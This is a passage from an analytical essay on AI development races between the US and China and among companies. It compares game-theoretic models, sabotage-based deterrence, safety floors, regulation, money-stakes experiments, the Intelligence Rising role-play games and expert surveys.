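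Using a model from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan argues that their model applies to the choice before a race begins. He models a race already under way and assumes that the rival will accelerate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change course at any time, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, states haven't yet committed themselves to racing.

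The models also differ on whether one side's restraint makes the world safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the most capable system determines the risk, so a leader that slows down reduces the danger even if its rival carries on for a while. In Tan's model, the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system, so waiting does not reduce the danger.

The first assumption seems closer to the facts for now. Chinese developers are months behind, so if all the leading American companies paused, an equally capable Chinese model would not appear the next day. Tan's assumption would fit better if the two countries were equally advanced and each believed the other was about to deploy a decisive system.

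It would also fit better if a government couldn't stop its own developers. Roussel and his co-authors acknowledge that they treat nations as single rational players. They also acknowledge that American parties compete for power in four-year cycles, which may reward decisions against the country's long-term interest. A rival that doubts that the US government can carry out a pause has less reason to offer one.

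### The case for keeping a lead

Supporters of an American lead can accept that racing is dangerous and still argue that a country well ahead of its rivals can stop and test its systems at the most dangerous moment, while a country level with them cannot. The lead would also give it a stronger bargaining position in talks, and it could still pause for testing if the talks failed.

Supporters of racing can also argue that it matters who wins. The winner might be careless, and Rendall and colleagues accept, though they oppose racing, that those who abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. The winner might also build a perfectly controllable system and use it to dominate everyone else. On this view, a cautious country that drops out only lets someone worse decide.

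The case for racing is stronger if an agreement is out of reach. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the leading Western companies largely say that they are working on safety while trying to win the race. This means giving up only as much safety as winning requires, which is hard to judge when nobody can see the rival clearly.

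### When a lead buys safety

The basic model supports part of this argument, because the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the laggard's enmity, or how much the laggard dreads losing. However, if the push to double the lead also doubled that enmity, the leader's safety would not improve. This could happen if Chinese leaders took American talk of dominance seriously.

The leader in that model spends all of its lead on safety, but a real leader might not. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into three parts, which are impatience, disregard for the harm to others and the contest with rivals. A larger lead over China eases only the third, and it does not ease the contest between American companies.

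How a country gets its lead also matters. Suppose two countries start level at Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold. One sprints for 12 months, while its rival and safety both progress at half that speed. The rival could then close the gap by sprinting for six months, but safety, at its slower pace, needs 12 months to catch up. The lead is therefore too short to cover the pause that the sprint made necessary. A lead gained by slowing the rival down, for example through export controls, does not have this drawback.

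The rival may also respond to a pause by racing. The table shows the results of Roussel and colleagues' formulas for leads of different sizes, assuming C is 2 and luck has a small effect. A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15, in the same units as the lead.

| Lead | What the two states do | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% |
| **0.1** | Both race | 15% |
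| **0.2** | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 6% |
| **0.4** | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 1% |

When the states are level, neither gains by breaking a mutual pause. Once the lead is more than about 0.03, the laggard would probably lose if both paused, so it races. A leader with a lead of 0.1 then has to race too, because a pause would let the laggard overtake it. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can pause and still probably win. These results support a large lead if the leader does pause. They also suggest that a small lead can be worse than none, because the laggard no longer has a reason to join a pause and the leader is still not secure. Nobody knows which of these cases describes the United States and China.

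Another problem with the argument about a careless winner is that both sides can believe it, though two rivals cannot both be the more careful one. In Tan's example, a state deploys first if the prize is worth more than 2. If it believes that its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 45 per cent, it deploys for any prize worth more than 1. If disaster also costs 20 instead of 10, it deploys for any prize at all. A state with this belief is therefore more willing to hurry the more it fears disaster. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials who find losing unacceptable might tolerate a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control.

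#### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) challenges the argument for racing on its own assumptions. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If they are right, China's government would see the American project as a threat to its survival, and might turn to sabotage or war before the project was finished. A country can't count on winning such a race peacefully unless its rival fails to notice or act. According to Roussel and colleagues' summary, the paper concludes that the danger of war and of losing control makes mutual restraint the only sound strategy, and that the obstacle is a lack of trust.

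A supporter of a U.S. lead could reply that the advantage might be large but not decisive. China would then have less reason to attack, but the United States would also lose less by coming second, so it would have less reason to take great risks to come first. *The Manhattan Trap* is more convincing against racing for permanent dominance than against keeping a modest lead and using it to test systems.

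### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states could restrain one another by force. As Fudenberg and Koh describe the idea, the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Each government would have little to gain from racing if it expected to lose its most advanced project as a result.

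In Tan's example, a reliable threat would let a state that waits expect 0 instead of −5, because its rival would not deploy either. A state would then deploy only if the prize were worth more than 12, rather than more than 2. The size of the disaster would again affect the decision, as it does in Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence, where waiting keeps the peace.

The threat of sabotage works only if each state can see what the other is building, but companies keep much of their progress secret until release. States must also agree on how much progress is too much, which is hard because AI improves gradually. A state might spread its computing power over many sites or hide it, and a cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks. A state that is behind could also use sabotage to catch up, even if the leader's project was safe.

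Bombing a data centre would be harder to undo, but Rendall and colleagues' doubts about an early strike apply here too. Each country might reasonably think the other was bluffing. If one ignored the other's threat, the country that made the threat would have to back down or risk a war. None of the models described here shows whether the gain in safety would outweigh the added danger of war.

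## How rivalry between states differs from competition inside one

A government that fears a rival's AI project might consider sabotage because no higher authority can order both countries to slow down. Companies in the same country share a government that can write one safety rule for all of them, inspect them and punish any that break it. But governments often leave these powers unused, and in a few ways two states can restrain each other more easily than several companies can.

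### An authority that can bind everyone

A rule that binds every company can reduce risk far more than one company's restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three AI companies in one country that divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable systems. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, each puts half its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A rule that binds all three, set to maximise their joint payoff, cuts that share to 0.06 per cent and the risk to 6 per cent. If only one company makes this cut, the other two reduce their share to 35 per cent, and the risk is still 57 per cent.

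The starting risk of 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are illustrations. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent.

The government also has to choose the right rule. If it makes every company in the model spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, but does not limit their speed, the companies race faster and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, calls for safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed.

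Nobody can impose a rule on the United States and China. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders, but either country can veto them. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and arms control treaties usually let them leave.

### Courts, liability and insurance

People harmed by a company's AI system can sue the company, which gives it a reason to take precautions that mainly protect others. Insurers may also charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it.

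This pressure weakens when the possible damage is much larger than the company's value. Suppose a company can spend $10 billion to remove a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The precaution would prevent $100 billion of expected damage. But if the company is worth $50 billion, it cannot pay more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion and it skips the precaution.

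Governments face even less legal pressure from abroad. They are largely immune from lawsuits in foreign courts, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction. A country harmed by another's AI accident could demand compensation or impose sanctions, but it would have to enforce the claim itself.

### What rivals can learn about each other

Companies in the same country learn a good deal about one another. Engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor. A regulator can also examine two companies' secrets without sharing them between the companies.

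Rival states rely more than domestic competitors do on spying, satellite images of data centres and whatever foreign companies publish. An inspection that proves a country is keeping an agreement may also expose its military weaknesses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites this problem as one explanation for why arms control is rare. International inspectors can help, as they do with nuclear material, but both sides have to trust them.

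More information can make a close race more dangerous, as in the basic model, but rivals need it to agree on a slower pace.

### Lost business and lost security

A company that loses an AI race loses customers and perhaps its independence. Its staff can find other jobs, and its investors usually own shares in other companies. A state that loses may fear for its territory or its political system. States therefore seem likely to have more enmity, in the basic model's sense, and to take greater risks.

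But enmity also depends on how much a competitor would lose in a disaster, and a company's owners cannot lose more money than the company is worth. If a company is worth $50 billion and coming second would cost it $40 billion, its enmity is 40/50, or 0.8, counting only money. A government that comes second still has a population to govern, which it might not have after a catastrophe, so its enmity may be much lower. Executives also want to stay alive, so their companies may be more cautious than this suggests. Even so, a government that takes the danger seriously could have more reason to be careful than a company.

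A government may also expect a military lead to be much more decisive than a company's head start in a market. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a company that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the market 55 per cent of the time, because customers can still switch to a later product.

### The security dilemma

Two states can end up racing even if neither wants to dominate the other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from the premise that states have no central authority above them, so they must look after their own security and want to preserve their relative power.

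Suppose country A worries that country B will use AI to break into its power grid. A builds an AI system that finds weaknesses in its own software so that engineers can repair them. The same system could also find weaknesses in B's. B cannot be sure that A will use it only for defence, so B builds one too, and A takes this as proof that its worry was justified. Both countries have hurried to build powerful systems without becoming any safer.

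Rivalry between states is a security dilemma, and it is more severe when one state cannot tell another's defensive preparations from offensive ones. General-purpose AI makes this especially difficult because the same model can write advertisements, repair software and help plan an attack. Export controls raise a similar problem. American officials may see them as protecting a lead, while Chinese officials may see them as preparation to use that lead against China.

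Companies seldom face a security dilemma. A company can guard its offices without threatening its competitors, and it can call the police. Its conflict with its competitors is real, because it wants their customers. Two states in a security dilemma, however, might both be content with the status quo if each could be sure of the other's intentions. Reassurance can therefore achieve more between states than between companies, though it is also harder to provide.

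### How many competitors there are, and whether they can leave

The international race is simpler in one respect, since it has only two leading competitors. Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a lot at stake together. In the model of companies in one country, the risk of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two companies to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five.

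A government can limit how many AI companies operate in its country. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this among the possible ways to ease a domestic race, along with companies sharing benefits or showing one another that they comply with safety rules. These are proposals for research, and the report does not settle how well they would work.

Companies can merge, which Armstrong and colleagues consider the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. A company can also leave the market, and its owners can invest elsewhere. States cannot merge, and a state that stops building AI still has to live with whatever the winner does. Two governments could set up a joint project, but each would have to share the technology it most wants to keep from the other.

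One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, thought industry could take very easy steps to make its own race less intense, and that small nudges from government could help. The expert was less certain about the international level. This is one opinion, but it is consistent with most of these differences.

### A safety floor on one side or both

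The basic model can show why it matters whether a rule reaches every competitor. A safety floor is a minimum level of safety that competitors must meet. Suppose two competitors choose their safety levels at the same time, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and both have an enmity of 0.8. The table compares three illustrative cases, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions, with ties going to the leader.

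| | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No floor** | 0.25 | 0.05 | Leader | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| **Floor of 0.6 on both** | 0.8 | 0.6 | Leader | 20% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| **Floor of 0.6 on the leader only** | 0.6 | 0.4 | Laggard | 60% | 0.08 | 0.40 |

With no floor, the leader stops at 0.25 because the laggard would overtake a more careful leader.

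When the floor applies to both, the laggard cannot go below 0.6. The leader can therefore choose 0.8 and still win, since its lead of 0.2 makes up the difference. Going higher would let the laggard win, and going lower would only add risk. Both competitors do better than they would without a floor.

When the floor applies only to the leader, the laggard can win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning is worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, while staying behind would be worth only 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The leader would like to cut its safety and win the race back, but the floor prevents it, so the leader gets 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

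The one-sided floor reduces the risk from 75 to 60 per cent. But the leader loses about two-thirds of its payoff, so its government has little reason to adopt the rule. A weaker one-sided floor can increase the risk. If the leader's floor is 0.3, the laggard wins with a safety level just under 0.1, and the risk is 90 per cent. Any one-sided floor between 0.25 and 0.45 makes the race more dangerous than having no floor.

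If all the serious competitors are in one country, a national law is like the safety floor that binds both sides, but if the leader's closest rival is abroad, a law in the leader's country is like the floor that binds only the leader.

The timing of the choices also matters. If the leader could commit to complete safety first, and the laggard believed it, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.8. The risk would be about 20 per cent, as with a floor on both. But the leader would get only 0.16, less than the 0.25 it gets from racing.

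In a more detailed model, Gan finds that rules adopted by only one country can raise the total risk. The model has a follower that starts six months behind the leading country and learns from its progress. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. Limiting the risk that the leading country's companies may create each month cuts that country's own risk, calculated without the follower, from 75 to 65 per cent, but raises the total risk to 97 per cent when the follower races. Making the companies use older models in their research cuts the leading country's own risk to 68 per cent but raises the total to 87 per cent.

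Both rules slow the leading country late in the race, when AI systems are most dangerous. The follower, which learns about safety half as fast, can then build equally powerful systems. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole race works better. If the leading country holds capability research at 5 per cent of computing power and safety research at 25 per cent from the start, the total risk falls to 41 per cent. These results assume that the danger from both countries ends once either of them finishes.

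### When rules cost more than they save

Even a rule that binds everyone has drawbacks. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) weigh them in *To regulate or not*, using a model whose competitors could be companies or countries. Some competitors always take precautions, some never do, and some start out careful and then copy their rival. Those who skip precautions finish sooner but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. Competitors tend to imitate whoever is doing well, so successful behaviour spreads.

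Suppose skipping precautions makes a competitor 1.5 times as fast, and a very large prize is close. Whether rules help depends on how likely a disaster is for those who skip them:

- Below 33 per cent, careless behaviour spreads, and the competitors are better off that way on average. Rules would cost them more than they save.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, the competitors would be better off if everyone were careful, but careless behaviour still spreads. Rules can help.
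- Above 78 per cent, the danger is enough to make most competitors careful, so rules change little.

Rules help when the chance of disaster is in the middle range, such as 60 per cent. If two competitors are both careful, they share the prize, and each share counts as 1. A careless competitor facing a careful one wins the whole prize, worth 2, gets it 1.5 times as fast and has a 40 per cent chance of keeping it, which is worth 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 over the same time. The careful competitor gets nothing. If both are careless, each gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by being careless whatever the other does, yet both do better if both are careful than if both are careless.

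Rules help in a wider range of situations when there are more competitors, because in a larger group at least one is likely to cut corners, and that competitor then wins.

Han and colleagues also find that the right kind of rule depends on how long the race will last. In their model, a regulator sometimes catches a careless competitor and takes away what it earned in that round. This has almost no effect when the final prize is near, because current earnings are tiny compared with the prize. For short races, they suggest that governments control the speed of development instead. In a very long race, competitors depend on current earnings, so the threat of getting caught matters much more. But careful behaviour usually spreads in such a race without a regulator, and strict monitoring can discourage risks worth taking.

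These results do not mean that a government should accept a 30 per cent chance of disaster, because Han and his co-authors measure welfare by what the competitors get on average. In some versions of the model a disaster also hurts other competitors, but the model does not count the public's losses. If it did, rules would start to help at a lower level of risk.

In that model, every competitor is equally likely to face every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulate networks in which a few competitors, called hubs, take part in many races at once and most take part in only a few. In these networks, careless behaviour is less common and rules are less necessary, although some are still needed when the prize is close.

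Cimpeanu and his co-authors then made some competitors permanently careful, starting with the most connected ones, the hubs. A few careful hubs changed how many others behaved. In a long race among a thousand competitors, making only the largest hub permanently careful usually made everyone careful. This happened even when more risk-taking would have been better for the group, so a rule aimed at a few companies could also stifle useful innovation.

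Regulating only the best-connected companies, or hubs, may not be enough. The benefit of hubs in Cimpeanu and colleagues' model depends on hubs earning more because they compete in more races, and it largely disappears when each competitor's payoff is divided by its number of rivals. Competitors in that model also imitate successful neighbours, while the companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* work out their own best responses and slow down only partly when one of them holds back. The result about hubs has little bearing on a race between two states, where there are no hubs.

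### Where the contrast is weaker

A government that can impose rules on its companies may choose not to. Regulators depend on companies for information and often hire from them, so they may come to share the companies' views. Officials may also fear that a strict rule would help a foreign rival.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this second line of reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its assumptions are that moving fast brings a lasting lead, that safety rules substantially slow innovation, and that the lead does more for national security than the missing rules would have. Abiri rejects all three and argues that the belief survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. If both governments reason this way, each can cite the other's light rules as grounds for relaxing its own.

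Parts of his case are open to doubt. As evidence that leads do not last, he notes that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, but a small difference in test scores can still mean a lag of many months. He acknowledges that much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental rules. Those findings may not apply to rules meant to slow AI development.

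Borders also separate companies less than they separate governments. A company can threaten to leave a strict country, and researchers can take jobs abroad. A participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* linked the race to lobbying for deregulation by "behemoth transnational entities". Knowledge also crosses borders. In the model of companies in one country, the companies would stop racing if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. But foreign companies could use those findings too.

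States also have tools that companies lack. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict competition, so companies may hesitate to agree on a slower pace of development. US guidance judges joint research ventures and common standards case by case, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* supports treating agreements on safety and research speed differently from agreements on prices. Antitrust law does not stop governments from making agreements with each other, and each can then order its own companies to comply.

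Rival states have limited their nuclear weapons by treaty, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Gan examines what a similar agreement to pause AI would need. In his main example, each country values a joint pause at 2.5, a race at 1 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret advance in time, cheating is worth about 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even if they are far from perfect, but at that detection rate a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

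The agreement also becomes harder to maintain over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. In the example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, and less than six if it starts two years in. Inspectors then have less time to notice, so more monitoring is needed and its cost rises. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months.

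An agreement is harder still if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because it could then catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. The two countries could not agree to a pause at the original cost of monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and the cost of monitoring does not include the harm from any military secrets that inspectors might reveal.

### How the two levels combine

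Domestic rules that slow capability research carry more risk when there is a foreign rival. Without one, the best common rule for the three companies holds capability research at 0.06 per cent of their computing power and leaves a risk of 6 per cent. In Gan's two-country model, a foreign follower would overtake them after about 14 months. To stay ahead until they finish, they need to spend at least 0.85 per cent on capability research. The total risk is then 72 per cent, because the long delay gives the follower's less careful programme more time to cause a catastrophe. If safety effort stays the same, the best share that keeps them ahead is 2.5 per cent, which leaves a total risk of 57 per cent, including 33 percentage points from the follower's systems.

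Competition at home can also keep a leading company from using its lead over a foreign rival to be more cautious. In the basic model, suppose the leader has one domestic rival 0.05 behind and one foreign rival 0.2 behind, and all three have an enmity of 0.8. The domestic rival limits the leader's safety to 0.05/0.8, or about 0.06, which leaves a risk of 94 per cent. The foreign rival alone would have allowed a safety level of 0.25 (0.2/0.8). A national law setting 0.25 as the minimum would restrain the domestic rival without letting the foreign one win, and the risk would fall to 75 per cent. With a higher minimum, the foreign rival would win. A national law can therefore reduce the risk without a treaty, but the size of the lead and the foreign rival's enmity limit by how much.

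Domestic competition also affects how a foreign government sees the race. Chinese officials can watch how fast American companies release models, but they can't easily tell whether those companies are competing for customers or serving a national plan. If they suspect a plan, they may press Chinese companies to move faster, and American officials will then see a rival speeding up. Competition between companies could thus draw two governments into a security dilemma that neither wanted. A domestic rule that visibly slowed the leading companies might calm the other government, if that government could check that the rule was working and did not use the delay to overtake them.

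## Experiments, exercises and expert surveys

A government that sees a rival speeding up may speed up too, but its reaction in the models is only an assumption. Researchers can't run experiments on governments, so they have watched people race for money, compared groups with individuals, put players in the roles of governments and companies, and asked experts what they expect.

### An AI race played for money

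In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and gave each the role of a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Players could see each other's past moves, earnings, risk and position. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

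Unsafe moves also earned more points. In each round, two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When an Unsafe player faced a Safe one, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had made Unsafe moves could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was highest for a winner who had made only Unsafe moves, at 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game. A winner who had made Unsafe moves half the time faced half that risk. Losers faced no such risk. The table shows players' expected earnings, calculated from these rules for a race of average length (nine rounds).

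| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One always Unsafe, one always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 5 |
| **60%** | 59 each | 27 each | 49 and 5 |
| **90%** | 59 each | 7 each | 12 and 5 |

When the maximum risk was 10 per cent, two players who always chose Unsafe did slightly better than two who always chose Safe. At 60 and 90 per cent, they did much worse. But even at 90 per cent, a player whose rival always chose Safe could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move. In a nine-round race, that move carried a 10 per cent risk of a setback but raised the player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99. Players therefore had a strong reason to choose Unsafe occasionally in every version.

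Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 338 participants, 44 per cent of them from South Africa. Before collecting data, they registered predictions that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both versions, and their attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, made no detectable difference.

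The researchers added the 10 per cent version later. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a difference that is barely statistically significant. (One caption in the paper states the opposite direction, but the paper's table of averages shows the most Unsafe play at 10 per cent.) Unsafe play fell by about eight percentage points when the maximum risk rose ninefold. In Han's earlier model of regulation, most competitors became careful when the danger exceeded 78 per cent. Real players took more risks than the model predicted, perhaps because an occasional Unsafe move did them so little harm.

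### What the players reacted to

When their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. In their fullest regression, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move is 0.607 (p = 0.002, so a link this strong would be very unlikely to appear by chance). For a player in an average position who chose Safe in the last round, this makes the odds of an Unsafe choice about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent.

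The effect of being ahead depended on what both players had just done. The table sums the coefficients from the same regression. The last column shows how often a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it after gaining one more step on the rival.

| Last round | Coefficient per step ahead | Chance of an Unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Both chose Safe** | −0.296 | 43% |
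| **Player Safe, rival Unsafe** | −0.078 | 48% |
| **Player Unsafe, rival Safe** | +0.170 | 54% |
| **Both chose Unsafe** | +0.205 | 55% |

Being ahead made players more careful if both had just chosen Safe, but it went with slightly more risk-taking if they had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Only the first of these four figures has its own significance test. It is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the regression leaves out players' first-round choices. The paper's title, which blames unsafe development on falling behind, therefore claims more than the regressions show.

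The rules also make a player's position hard to interpret. All the players moved at the same speed except when they chose Unsafe, so the player ahead was always the one who had made more Unsafe moves. The experiment is therefore a poor test of the theory that leaders can more easily choose safety, in which a leader is ahead because it is more capable.

The effect of the rival's last move is better supported but also uncertain. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Part of the pattern may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these coefficients as causal effects, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

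They also built a model of a population in which people imitate successful strategies. When success strongly influences what people imitate, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the best strategy is to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90 per cent it is to open with Safe and then copy. The model fits the experiment best when success has very little influence on imitation, which suggests that much of the players' behaviour was noise. The researchers chose the model's strategies after seeing the data, so the fit is not an independent test.

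The experiment gives little evidence on whether competition itself makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe moves earned more in each round even without the prize, so people might have chosen them often when playing alone. A version without a rival would show how much competition increased the number of unsafe moves.

The players also represented companies. A setback hurt only the winner, so the experiment leaves out the shared danger that gives rivals in Fudenberg and Koh's model a reason to slow down together.

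### Groups and individuals

Heads of state rarely decide alone, and they decide on behalf of others. Psychologists have found that groups usually compete harder than individuals, a pattern they call the discontinuity effect. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) tested this effect on 398 students at the University of Southampton. Some played a single round of a game such as the prisoner's dilemma against another person. Others believed they belonged to a group of about ten, which would choose by majority vote and play against another group.

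In the standard version, two cooperating players got 60 credits each and two competing players got 40 each. If only one competed, that player got 80 and the other got 20. In other versions, one side had more control over its own earnings or the other side's. Across all versions, 74 per cent of those in groups chose to compete, compared with 63 per cent of individuals (p = 0.042). In the standard version the figures were 69 and 43 per cent, but the experiment was too small to show that the gap really was wider there.

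Students in groups trusted the other side less than students acting alone did, and cared more about out-earning it. The desire to come out ahead matched the pattern of competitive choices most closely. If governments share this desire, they may race for relative advantage even when both would do better by holding back.

Wildschut and Insko list several other explanations. Members of a group can encourage one another to act selfishly, and they can escape personal blame for what the group decides. They may also feel obliged to put their own side first, or tell themselves that they are competing for the group's sake. Research they cite found that people prone to guilt compete less than others when they play for themselves, but more when they play for a group and have its welfare in mind. An official who would risk trusting a rival in private life might feel it was wrong to take that risk with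 the country's security.

A meta-analysis of 48 experiments found that groups were more competitive than individuals. Researchers have also found this effect among Dutch and Japanese participants, in diaries of everyday life and in a task where people traded folded paper figures. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* found it in a negotiation over several issues, and only one of the 48 experiments had a larger sample. The paper also connects the effect with accountability, which suggests that leaders who must answer to their own side may find it harder to be generous to the other.

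When power was unequal, the stronger side competed 80 per cent of the time and the weaker side 65 per cent. This is a reason to doubt that a leading country would automatically use its advantage to be careful. However, power in the experiment meant control over the payoffs, which isn't the same as a technological lead.

These students never met their groups or discussed the choice, so the experiment measured how people behave when they think of themselves as part of a group. They also played only once, whereas governments deal with each other repeatedly, which may make cooperation easier.

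The experiments also differ from AI races because every member of a group expected the same earnings, whereas a company, a ministry and an army can gain or lose different things from the same national decision. Companies are groups too, so the discontinuity effect might intensify races between companies as well as races between states. It gives no reason to expect states to behave worse than companies.

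### Playing out an AI race

Role-play exercises can include spying, treaties, elections and conflicts between a government and its companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two of the game's four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

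Each turn represents two years, in which a team can take two policy actions and divide its research effort among projects. It can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator decides the results. If a team deploys the game's most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll helps determine whether that AI is safe.

Five of the 43 sessions took place at effective altruism conferences, where many attendees already worried about AI. The rest were for existing groups, including AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

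Some patterns came up repeatedly:

- Companies almost always raced one another when research was public. They stressed safety when talking to governments, but put most of their own effort into more capable systems until near the end.
- Governments usually competed by backing companies. They raced each other directly in a large minority of games.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI.
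- Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop that AI jointly. Usually at least one team then broke it in secret.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game and many players knew about the risks. But sessions averaged less than five hours, so a team that waited might not have had another chance to deploy. Players also faced no real consequences, which may have made them more willing to take risks.

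#### Divisions inside the two countries

American players spent much of their time on elections, which came every two turns. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, trust and agreements with other countries usually suffered. American companies often bargained with their government for favourable rules and sometimes acted without its knowledge. The players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company were assigned to separate teams, but they often sat together and planned jointly without being told to.

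Players found nationalisation easier in China than in the United States. This is better evidence of what the players believed than of how far either country behaves as a single actor. Twenty-one sessions took place in Britain, seven in the United States and eight entirely online, and none of the locations listed in the paper is in China. The facilitators also made it harder for the American government to take over a company, by adding checks for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge, so the difference came partly from the rules of the game.

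#### What the games can show

Other results also depend on the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The paper reports the recollections of three facilitators, who helped invent the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and the paper gives few exact counts. It has no comparison group of games without a foreign rival.

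The game's main purpose was to teach people about the risks of advanced AI and let them explore possible futures. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), written after 30 sessions of an earlier version, also presents role play as a way to find important decisions and gaps in research. For these purposes, a sequence of events only needs to be believable. A planner could learn from a game that a broken treaty might lead to a cyberattack without learning how likely that is.

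*The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game, apparently Intelligence Rising, as evidence that a state losing the race to superintelligence might attack. It says that runners-up "regularly" enter direct military conflict. Informed players in these games did often consider an attack reasonable. But if players expect an attack because they have read about the danger, their choices are not independent evidence for it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also give a cyber operation as their example of an attack, which is a much smaller step than bombing a data centre.

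### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* collected expert estimates about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

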